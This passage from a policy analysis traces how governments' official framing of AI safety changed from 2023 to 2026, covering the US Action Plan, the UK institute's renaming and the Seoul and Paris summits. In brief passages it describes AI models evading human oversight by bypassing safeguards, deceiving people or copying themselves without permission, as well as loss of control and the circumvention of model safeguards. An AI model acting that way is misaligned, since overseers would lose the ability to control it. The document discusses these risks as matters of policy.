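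However, together they fill less than two of the plan's 23 pages, and they come at the end, after data centres, worker training and exports. The introduction has one sentence on preventing misuse and theft and monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks", and much of the rest is about speed.

The officials also gave a new reason for testing American models. They wrote that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its models are probably "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This makes testing part of the competition with China, so an administration that dislikes talk of safety can still fund it. The reasoning is sound but limited. If a model can help an American design a pathogen, a Chinese model may be able to do the same a year later, but focusing on what adversaries might do with such a model draws attention away from what the American one might do.

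Officials no longer named loss of control as a danger in the plan, yet they proposed more research that could help prevent it. They wrote that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and proposed that DARPA lead a programme on control, robustness and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Their stated reason was that armed forces cannot rely on a system that behaves unpredictably "where lives are at stake". In its commentary on the plan, ARI highlighted this proposal and described the opacity of AI models as a serious national security risk.

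A scientist who wants to detect a model's hidden aims could apply for the same money as one who wants a dependable targeting system, and the two might even use the same methods. But if money runs short, officials who think only of military reliability will have no reason to prefer the research on hidden aims.

The administration gave no evidence for these judgements. Nearly all of the plan's 30 footnotes cite laws, executive orders and government documents. The only research paper cited is about detecting deepfakes, and none of the footnotes cites a test of whether AI can help with weapons or hacking. Biden had not cited any such tests either, but by July 2025 officials had a long record of them to draw on, and their warning about pathogens is consistent with that record. They may have relied on classified work or on what CAISI's staff told them.

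### What studies of official texts found

Two academic studies have analysed the language of American AI policy more systematically, but neither separates Trump's administration from Biden's. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) studied official texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025, including Biden's order and the EU's AI Act. For each of the three, they used software to build a network of terms that appeared within 15 words of each other, generally keeping pairs that did so more often than chance would predict.

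In the American network, "risk" had the most connections, with links to about 39% of the other terms. "Safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts and with "health" in the European texts. In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments use similar words for different things, with Americans treating AI as a system to improve, Europeans as a product to certify, and Chinese officials as part of the infrastructure of society.

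This suggests that "safety" in American policy was often about whether a system works properly rather than whether it could cause a catastrophe. But the study combined all the American texts into one network, so it would not show a change in January 2025. The other prominent American terms include "right", "privacy", "education" and "employment", which sound much more like Biden's programme than Trump's. The method also cannot distinguish a warning from a denial, because "AI poses a risk" and "AI poses no risk" would create the same link.

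Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, asked how Americans had come to treat AI as a security matter. They chose 25 texts from government departments, technical organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*, labelled passages using a list of 30 themes, and looked at which themes occurred together. They distinguished between a language of threats, which names an enemy and demands urgent and exceptional action, and a language of risks, which calls for ordinary institutions to prevent a possible harm.

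Biden's order mainly used the language of risks, and its most common labels were "risk" (42%) and "regulation" (20%). At the same time, other parts of his government used the language of threats, and a 2024 State Department statement used neither. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the differences to what each department does and how it is organised. If they are right, a reader who compares a 2023 White House order with a 2025 Commerce Department statement may mistake a difference between departments for a change of policy.

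Their counts may also help explain why warnings of catastrophe might fade when a government talks more about its enemies. They found the label "catastrophic" with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. People who wrote about catastrophe and people who wrote about adversaries seem to have been having separate conversations, and Vance had joined the one about adversaries when he spoke in Paris.

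That is only a hint, because twenty-five texts are a small sample, many of them did not come from the government, and a label such as "control" could cover anything from arms control to control over a machine. The article was submitted in November 2024, so the texts analysed probably all predate Trump's return. They can show that the language of threats was already available in Washington, but not how much more the new administration used it.

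### The administration's case and the reply to it

Trump's officials thought the greatest danger was coming second in AI. They argued in the Action Plan that whichever country has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. On this view, anything that slows American companies, including precautions against dangers that may never arise, would weaken the country's defences. The officials also argued that it was too early for extensive rules, and Vance repeated his argument that such rules help established companies. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his speech for rejecting "risk-averse" European regulation and defending "permissionless innovation", or letting people build things without asking the state first.

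The new administration described Biden's order more harshly over time. In July 2025 it wrote that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". In December, Trump called it "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The later description is hard to defend, since Biden never required a company to get permission before training or releasing a model.

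The earlier complaint has some basis. Biden had told officials to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training, release and use of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. A company reading that in 2023 could reasonably have expected further rules. No one can know whether those rules would have been onerous, because Trump cancelled the order before anyone wrote them. Someone could also make this complaint about regulation while believing that the danger was real.

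Some of the plan's supporters came from groups that take catastrophic risk seriously. Bullock was "particularly excited" about the proposal to test frontier models for national security risks. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was pleased that the administration was "taking AI security and reliability seriously". Their approval counts for more than a free-market think tank's, because they had wanted government testing and might have lost it. It may also be partly tactical, since Wildeford said in the same sentence that the institute hoped to continue working with the administration, which gives it good reason to praise the parts of the plan it likes.

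After Vance's speech, the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening international rift over AI, which critics warned could lead to the downfall of human progress. Biometric Update's *White House AI action plan charts high-stakes path to global dominance* found that the plan left concerns about safety, civil liberties and privacy unresolved.

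The administration's argument that American models preview what foreign ones will later be able to do also creates a problem for its wider case, because it implies that Americans will be the first to build any model that is dangerous in itself. A lead over China does not protect against an accident with such a model in the United States. The lead could allow time for careful testing, but only if somebody is willing to use it that way, and the White House did not say in July 2025 what CAISI or a developer should do if a test went badly.

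## Why was the UK AI Safety Institute renamed?

Labour's victory in the July 2024 general election cannot by itself explain why the government softened its tone on catastrophic AI risk seven months later, because the change of government at first brought a stricter policy. Labour had promised legal duties for the companies that build the most powerful AI models, a step that Rishi Sunak's government had declined to take, and ministers repeated the promise into early 2025. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. He did not mention the promised law when he explained why.

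### Labour's promise of a law

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party treated AI safety rules as part of its plan for growth. In the economic chapter, *Kickstart economic growth*, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It also promised to support the AI industry, remove planning barriers to data centres and set up an office to help regulators approve new technology faster.

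Kyle had been more specific in opposition. The day after the election, the AI policy newsletter Transformer noted that he had promised to make frontier AI companies release their safety data and to put AISI on "a statutory footing", meaning a basis in law. Computer Weekly had reported a similar commitment to compulsory safety reports.

Ministers sounded less certain within two weeks of taking office. On 17 July, King Charles read out their plans for new laws. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful AI models. The published text names bills on subjects from bus services to football, but none on AI. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) counted more than 35 bills and noted that ministers had not proposed a specific AI law. Villegas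 (2024), in *King's Speech*, still called the announcement a "major shift" from Sunak's policy. Ministers had not said what the law would contain or when they would introduce it. Trump won three and a half months later, so he cannot be the only reason for their hesitation.

Trump's victory did not make the government drop the plan either. Kyle defended it to MPs on 3 December, four weeks after the American election (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He praised Sunak for founding AISI, said that frontier AI had become too powerful to leave to a voluntary code, and doubted that anyone could justify doing so on television.

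The modest law Kyle described would have made companies' existing voluntary safety commitments binding without changing their content. Labour's policy was stricter than Sunak's because companies could no longer have abandoned those commitments. Kyle also planned to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day, to stop it from having "games played with it by any Minister of the day, including me".

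### The growth plan of January 2025

Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, had commissioned a plan for AI within days of the election from Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January, Clifford urged ministers to "be on the side of innovators". He wanted at least 20 times more public computing power for AI research by 2030, special zones where companies could build data centres quickly, and British companies at the frontier of AI.

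Clifford also used "risk" differently from the governments at Bletchley. He judged the risks from "underinvesting and underpreparing" to be much greater than the risks from doing too much. He was weighing the danger of missing an economic transformation against the danger of wasting public money, and did not include catastrophe in the comparison.

Yet he recommended that ministers continue to support and grow AISI, and expand its research on testing models, "foundational safety" and helping society withstand the effects of AI. He called the institute's success a growing source of international influence for Britain. He argued that any new regulation of frontier models should preserve the trust AISI had built with the companies.

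Ministers accepted this recommendation in the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published the same day. In a foreword that reads like a growth plan, Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and promised to make Britain an "AI superpower", a phrase the Conservative minister Michelle Donelan had used in March 2023. But in the table of commitments, ministers agreed to consult on a law to address the "critical risks" of the next generation of models, and said they intended to make AISI a statutory body. They gave spring 2025 as the date.

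Ministers said much the same elsewhere, and they used the word "safety" freely until a few weeks before Kyle removed it from AISI's name. In a reply to MPs, described in SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, they agreed that Britain needed an AI law and said they would publish their proposals shortly. In a statement on cyber security early in 2025, available from UK Parliament, they again promised "binding requirements" and a stronger role for the AI Safety Institute. Shortly before the Paris summit, Kyle told the same committee that the new International AI Safety Report was a landmark for "international collaboration on AI safety".

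The law had not been passed by the end of spring 2025. Labour sources told the Guardian in February that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Later in 2025, Ritchie and colleagues still described the promise as unfulfilled. In July, an MP asked whether AISI would receive statutory powers. The junior technology minister, Feryal Clark, replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that regulators should deal with "most AI systems" at the point of use. This was the Conservative policy of March 2023, and it did not really answer the question, because Labour's promise concerned a handful of companies whose models are unlike most AI systems.

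### How Kyle explained the new name

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. His speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, contains both the most dismissive and the most alarming official British language of that month. He began by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promising growth, lower taxes and a smaller state. He then discussed hackers who use AI to write malicious code, and criminals who stole $25 million by imitating bank officials on a video call. Near the end, he said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

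That warning is blunter than the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed and which refers to a "potential" for catastrophic harm. Kyle gave it in the speech where he removed "safety" from the institute's name. He also said that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control".

That day's press release left all of this out and covered only what hostile or criminal people might do. Anyone who read only the press release would have concluded that ministers were no longer interested in loss of control. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described "a definite shift towards cybersecurity".

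Ten days later Kyle gave Parliament a fuller explanation in a written statement and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the committee he had addressed in December. In the letter he offered several reasons, which support different conclusions.

He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on weapons, hacking and crime, which the press release had set out. He added that it matched "public expectations" of such a body, but cited no poll or consultation. He wrote that AISI would not work on "bias or freedom of speech" because his department dealt with those matters elsewhere. He gave two examples, a competition that funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI and work on checking that businesses can adopt AI safely, but neither, as he described them, concerns freedom of speech.

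He turned to evidence only after this, writing that the abilities most relevant to national security had been rising for 18 months. He gave the committee no figures, although he had told the Munich audience that in 2024 models had performed at PhD level for the first time on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that people could get round the safeguards of every model AISI had tested. In the letter, he used the trend to argue for studying these risks, but it would have equally supported having an AI Safety Institute.

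Kyle raised loss of control last in his letter, in a paragraph about the risks of "tomorrow". He attributed the warning to Yoshua Bengio's report and left out his own remark that such a loss would be catastrophic, but he wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves. "Security" therefore has a wider meaning in the letter than in the press release, since a model that escapes its operators' control could threaten the country without any hostile person directing it.

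Kyle did not mention the AI bill or repeat his promise to make AISI independent of ministers in the letter, the press release, the speech or the written statement. Ten weeks earlier, at a session chaired by Onwurah, he had said that ministers should not be able to play games with the institute. Now he had changed its name himself and announced which subjects it would not work on. His reasons may have been good, but the episode shows why an institute inside a government department might benefit from legal protection.

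### The institute before and after

AISI's founding paper of November 2023 and official statements made after February 2025 show what the institute was supposed to do under each name.

| | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons and hacking | Planned as one of four areas for testing | First in ministers' descriptions of its work | More emphasis |
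| Crime | No separate team announced | New team working with the Home Office on fraud, child sexual abuse and other crimes | Substance |
| Effects on society | Another of the four areas | Bias and freedom of speech ruled out as a focus | Narrower remit |
| Loss of control | Another of the four areas | Still in the remit in October 2025 | Less prominent in publicity |
| Choice of models to test | Frontier models, some before release | Models from any country, including downloadable ones | Wider instructions |
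| Legal status | Part of a government department; ministers promise to change this | Part of a government department | None |
| Money | £100 million committed in 2023 | £240 million allocated in June 2025 | Funding continued |

The budget is the best evidence that ministers still valued the work. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI received £240 million of the £2 billion for carrying out Clifford's plan. About 12% of the money for the government's main AI growth programme therefore went to an institute that studies the risks of AI. Because a spending review sets budgets for several years, the figure doesn't show that AISI's funding more than doubled from its founding sum.

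Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak had put in charge of the original taskforce, was also still AISI's chair when Kyle renamed it. Kyle described the staff as the largest government team in the world working on AI's capabilities and risks, and Clifford had suggested recruiting more top researchers to it.

The new criminal misuse team gave AISI work on child sexual abuse and fraud. These crimes do terrible harm, but few people would call them catastrophic risks, because they do not kill people on the scale that governments feared at Bletchley. Kyle could point to a real increase in these crimes, telling the Munich audience that reports of AI-generated child abuse images found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year. The team does not have to take scientists away from research on weapons or loss of control, but it does compete for the same budget.

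Kyle's instruction to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" may have mattered more for catastrophic risk. He had mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek earlier in the Munich speech. Researchers can test a downloadable model such as DeepSeek's without asking its developer, so AISI would depend less on the goodwill of companies. Kyle said that the government could not discuss the test results publicly but would share them with allies. AISI did later publish a summary of its testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

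Evidence about loss of control is thinner, but it points towards continuity. In March 2025, AISI launched its first research fund under the new name. The UK government advertised the £5 million fund mainly as a defence against misuse, but also invited proposals for protecting critical systems from failure, which is an ordinary safety problem. In SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, Hogarth said the grants of up to £200,000 each could help in "ensuring human oversight over autonomous systems". That October, Baroness Lloyd, a government minister in the House of Lords, included "risks from autonomous systems" in the institute's work (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). These sources describe only a remit and one small fund, so they do not show how many of AISI's scientists were studying loss of control.

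Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, described AISI's general mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, which hardly sounds like the mission of a security agency. The AI Security Institute, by then part of the Cabinet Office, still used almost the same words in 2026.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, instead feared that under the new name officials might use "the banner of security" to approve AI systems for military use after only superficial checks (Khlaaf, 2025). Attackers can extract sensitive data from models trained on it, so using such models in defence systems could make a country less secure. She wanted rigorous testing by people who had no partnerships with AI companies.

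Ministers' plans gave her reason for concern. On the day they renamed the institute, they also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI evaluates, to explore using its assistant Claude in public services. A separate government unit had negotiated the agreement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would keep working with AISI on evaluation. But the same government was now judging a company's products and hoping to benefit from them. In Munich, Kyle presented the government's partnerships with AI companies as a strength, saying it worked with them to test new models' abilities and risks scientifically. He also said this testing was "not a barrier to market access", which may reassure companies but implies that a bad result would not stop a release.

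The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds raised the same weakness in May 2026. According to Westminster Brief, she told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review Britain's voluntary approach. The minister answered that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Enforcing the law afterwards is a reasonable response to an illegal image, but it would be little use against a model that had helped someone release a virus.

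### Weighing the explanations

Kyle and Hogarth presented the new name as a more accurate description of the institute's existing work. Hogarth said that its focus "from the start has been on security", and Kyle's written statement (2025) referred to "the priorities that they have always focused on". Considerable evidence supports this. Three of the four areas in the founding paper survived, and AISI had ties with the security services before it was renamed. In November 2024 it became a partner in a government laboratory for AI security research, alongside the intelligence agency GCHQ, as reported in Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*.

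"Always" goes too far, however, because the founding paper also covered effects on society. The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa says AISI replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". That is a real narrowing, but it seems to have begun before the new name, since Clifford was already using "societal resilience" in January. The UK government was inconsistent about how much was changing. In its press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work would stay the same, while the surrounding text called the announcement a "reset" and the institute "revitalised". Above all, if AISI had always worked on security, ministers could have given it the more accurate name at any time since July 2024, so a clearer remit does not explain why they chose February 2025.

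Labour's growth agenda explains more of the tone. Ministers announced the new name under a headline about unleashing growth, and argued that public confidence in the institute would encourage people to use AI. Their desire for investment could also have made them reluctant to burden companies. But growth had been Labour's first mission since before the election, and until January Labour had pursued it while also planning a law and a larger AI Safety Institute. Clifford's growth plan gave ministers no reason to drop the word "safety", and "security" does not obviously reassure the public or attract investors any better.

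The American explanation fits the timing best. In mid-January, ministers promised to make the AI Safety Institute a statutory body. Trump then took office, and JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the summit's statement. In mid-February, three days after Vance's speech, Kyle announced the institute's new name.

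Kyle's wording also seems to have been chosen with Washington in mind. In all four texts about the new name, he denied that AISI's role included policing speech, though nothing in its four founding areas suggests that it ever had. "They are not looking into freedom of speech," he said in Munich. The denial would have puzzled most British voters, but it made sense to an American audience because Trump's supporters had spent more than a year associating AI safety with censorship and political bias. In the Munich speech, Kyle also praised American companies for taking security risks seriously.

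Still, no minister has said that Britain changed the name to please Trump, and the Labour sources who spoke to the Guardian were explaining the delay to the bill, not the new name. Kyle may have anticipated what the new administration would like, but he was not copying an American decision, because the United States kept its own AI Safety Institute under that name until June. DeepSeek's release in the same few weeks is another possible reason for stressing national security, and it would have applied under any president. Most likely, ministers with a growth programme already wanted to sound less cautious, and Trump's arrival persuaded them to act when they did. The change was easy to make because much of AISI's work already fitted the new name.

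New evidence can explain some of what AISI did. Better models and more AI-assisted crime are good reasons to set up a criminal misuse team, test Chinese models and keep funding the scientists. But the findings Kyle cited gave him no reason to prefer "security" to "safety", because the trend went back to the summer of 2023, well before Labour took office, and his examples included AI agents that act with little human instruction.

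In December, Kyle had argued that Britain needed binding rules because frontier AI was becoming so powerful. By February he was citing test results that supported this argument and gave him even less reason to delay the law, but he had stopped mentioning the rules. Oliver Ritchie, first author of the history of British AI policy, has campaigned for ministers to keep their promise. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026), he conceded that the case for regulation in 2024 had "leaned heavily on hypothetical future AI capabilities", but argued that models with those capabilities had since arrived. If he is right, the case for the law, which Labour had still not passed, was stronger in 2026 than in 2024.

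## Did official framing also shift where governments had not changed?

Official framing shifted in several places where no election had replaced the government, and in two of them it shifted before either Labour or Trump came to power. South Korea added new subjects to the agenda of the AI summits in May 2024 but kept the warnings about catastrophic risk. By then France, whose president had held office since 2017, had spent months resisting the emphasis on such risk, and it left out some of the warnings.

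### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK, which Rishi Sunak still led, hosted the second AI summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, with a chapter on each goal. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives both texts in full. In the innovation chapter, ministers promised start-ups and universities easier access to AI resources and encouraged companies to use low-power chips. In the inclusivity chapter, they wrote about digital literacy and sharing the benefits with developing countries.

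Safety made up a smaller share of the topics than it had at Bletchley, but the ministers' chapter on it was more precise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. They described two ways a frontier model could pose "severe risks". It could give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight by bypassing its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also set themselves the task of working out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

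Ministers sharpened their warnings and asked for more data before anyone had published strong evidence that models helped would-be attackers, so test results did not prompt the shift.

AI companies also made their strongest safety promises at Seoul. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, the French company Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu, signed a set of voluntary commitments. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to:

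- assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- publish all this in a safety framework before the French summit.

In the extreme case, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk. This was a remarkable commitment for competing businesses, but each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them. It could also change its approach later if it published its reasons.

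The promises had some effect. By the time of the Paris summit, CSIS found, many of the companies had complied, and the UK government had added more signatories. Labour ministers stood by the agreement, which their Conservative predecessors had negotiated. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of July 2025, Clark (2025) told MPs that the government expected every signatory to keep its promises, and that the renamed AI Security Institute was discussing the frameworks with all the major developers.

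The Conservatives were also comfortable with the wider agenda. The opening summary of the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* includes the importance of "innovation and inclusivity", and in the same document Michelle Donelan calls the Seoul agreements "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda". Seoul is therefore a poor example of a retreat from safety. It does show that when Sunak and Biden were both in office, governments already wanted to discuss growth and access alongside danger.

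### France before the Paris summit

France had changed its position on regulating powerful models well before it hosted an AI summit. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the change through the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. France proposed extending the act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and argued for voluntary self-regulation, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI".

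Emmanuel Macron was president on both dates, but by the second, France had a company to protect. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, and one of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been Macron's minister for digital affairs. O warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. Kraus thinks Mistral helps explain France's shift, and the timing is consistent with that.

France signed the Bletchley Declaration in the same season that it tried to weaken the main binding rules for the models the declaration was about. It "almost sank" the EU's AI Act, according to Pouget's July 2024 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. Signing a warning about catastrophe commits a government to little, and France's behaviour in Brussels was a better guide to what it would do as summit host.

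France had several prime ministers during 2024, and parliament voted one of them out two months before the summit. These changes matter little here because President Macron was responsible for the summit, and his special envoy, Anne Bouverot, led the preparations.

### What France did with the summit

Macron's team renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists them as public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety fell under trust in AI. Working groups on these themes had been meeting since the summer of 2024, so France had settled the outline of its agenda before Trump won.

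In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers still promised work on "the serious risks that could result from malicious use" and on AI's effects on cyber security. They also planned to review the companies' voluntary commitments. Loss of control was not on the agenda. When an interviewer asked Bouverot about it, she said there was "no evidence of that risk today".

That was too strong, given what testers had already found in OpenAI's o1. Bouverot could fairly have said that the evidence was early and came from laboratories. She also said she wanted to work from scientific consensus, so it is odd that her summit gave such a small place to the International AI Safety Report, the closest thing to a consensus document.

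Two accounts agree that the report had a small role at the Paris summit. CSIS describes its chair, Yoshua Bengio, as omnipresent at the side events, while leaders at the main event talked about investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was in Paris, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisers had "relegated" discussion of the report to a back room. He added that the safety frameworks companies had promised at Seoul came up only at hastily arranged meetings in hotels. Ó hÉigeartaigh says he had expected France to respect the Bletchley process, so he was writing as a disappointed attendee.

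France had serious reasons for widening the agenda. The organisers pointed out in the press kit that only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. They worried that a few private companies would control the technology, and cited a forecast that AI's energy needs in 2026 would be ten times those of 2023. Macron invited more than 1,000 people, compared with about 100 whom Sunak had invited to Bletchley. They came from over 100 countries, many of which had more immediate worries than an AI system escaping control. Bouverot told the news agency AFP that France did not want to spend its time "talking only about the risks", as reported in The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*.

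Macron's speech on the first evening was mostly aimed at attracting investment. He announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and said France was "back in the race" (Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He offered investors nuclear electricity, 35 sites for data centres and the streamlined procedures used to rebuild Notre-Dame, and told them, "Let's rush." He still supported some regulation. He promised to protect copyright and children, and BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes him defending rules as necessary "for AI to move forward".

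The consultancy Public First offers a more general explanation in *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit*. It argues that politicians moved from worrying about extreme risks to pursuing opportunities because far more people were using AI by 2025 and liked it, governments everywhere needed growth, and DeepSeek had shown that a newcomer could build an advanced model. Public First had produced research with Microsoft and Google Cloud on the economic value of digital technology, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Still, better evidence of AI's benefits is easy to overlook as a reason for official framing to change. It can justify more official talk about benefits, but it does not make catastrophe less likely and so cannot justify leaving catastrophe out.

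### What the Paris statement contains

The joint statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, sets out six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, good jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories announced a platform and incubator for public interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and agreed to create a network of observatories on AI's effects in the workplace.

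The paragraph on safety is five lines long. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only danger they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", meaning disinformation. CSIS judged that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, which is right in substance, although the word still appears. The signatories did not mention weapons, hacking, loss of control or the International AI Safety Report. They also did not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

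Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had warned in Seoul about models that evade human oversight, 21 signed this statement nine months later, although it left the subject out. Australia, France, India and Spain were among them, and in each the same president or governing party was in power on both dates. France wrote the text, and most governments will sign a vague document whose aims they share, so the signatures should not be read as 21 separate changes of mind, but none of the 21 cared enough about the omission to refuse.

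American pressure may have helped keep existential risk out of the statement, but France needed little persuading. Ó hÉigeartaigh repeats a report in *The Times* that the US government had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If the report is accurate, France ignored two of the three demands, because the final text includes a priority on sustainability and several references to UN initiatives. France left out only existential risk, which Macron's own envoy had treated as science fiction.

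The dates support the same conclusion. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU delegations had the text by 7 February, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the final version matched an earlier leaked draft. JD Vance spoke on 11 February, so his speech cannot have changed the wording. American negotiators could have changed it after Trump's inauguration, but they had less than three weeks before drafting ended.

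The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Transformer that the text's failure to address catastrophic risk was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and expected AI to match human abilities by 2027, or almost certainly by 2030. Amodei sells the technology he warns about, but his complaint about timing had some force, because models had improved enormously since Bletchley while governments were saying less about what might go wrong.

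Others, including the philosopher John Tasioulas, welcomed the move away from rhetoric about existential threats towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work (University of Oxford, *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*). The disagreement repeats the 2023 dispute about whether attention to extreme risks crowds out present harms. Ministers in Seoul covered both in a single document, which suggests that it need not.

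### Why Britain and the United States refused

Britain and the United States had different reasons for refusing to sign the text. Neither government objected that it contained too many warnings about catastrophe, since it contained hardly any.

British officials said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with "harder questions" about national security. Ministers repeated this explanation for months. Clark told MPs in March that Britain had worked hard to reach an agreed text and had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cyber security and work. In a July 2025 letter, Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated it and said the government still intended to introduce an AI law.

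Britain's complaint about security fits the declaration, which does not mention hostile use of AI. It also fits the policy Peter Kyle announced three days later when he renamed AISI. But Britain had signed earlier declarations with little practical detail, and the government admitted that it agreed with much of this one. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was hard to tell what ministers disagreed with.

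Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington when it refused to sign the AI communique. Downing Street denied this, saying "This isn't about the US." Tasioulas nevertheless thought strategic alignment with the US was part of the reason, and UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, welcomed the refusal as a way to keep "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a Downing Street spokesman also said that the government had always wanted "safety" to be "baked into AI from the outset". By the end of that week, the institute's name no longer included the word "safety".

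The Law Gazette noted that the Trump administration had declined to set out its reasons. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These complaints match Trump's objections to other international agreements and to diversity programmes, and none concerns how dangerous AI is.

### Other governments

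The table lists France alongside the other cases. A country belongs in the comparison group only for the period when its government stayed the same.

| Case | Change of government | Change of framing | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | None in the presidency | Safety reduced to part of one theme; loss of control left off the summit agenda | Summer 2024 to February 2025 |
| European Union | None; Ursula von der Leyen begins a second term | More stress on investment, and a liability proposal withdrawn; duties on systemic risk kept | February to August 2025 |
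| South Korea | None until June 2025 | Innovation and inclusivity added to safety; then a law that promotes AI and regulates it | May and December 2024 |
| Canada | New leader, same party | Less stress on warnings and regulation | March to June 2025 |
| China | None | More official attention to loss of control | From September 2024 |
| G7 leaders' statement | Mixed: new governments in the US, UK and Germany | "Safety" absent; prosperity and adoption stressed | June 2025 |
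| Delhi summit | None in India, the host | "Impact" replaces "action" in the name | February 2026 |

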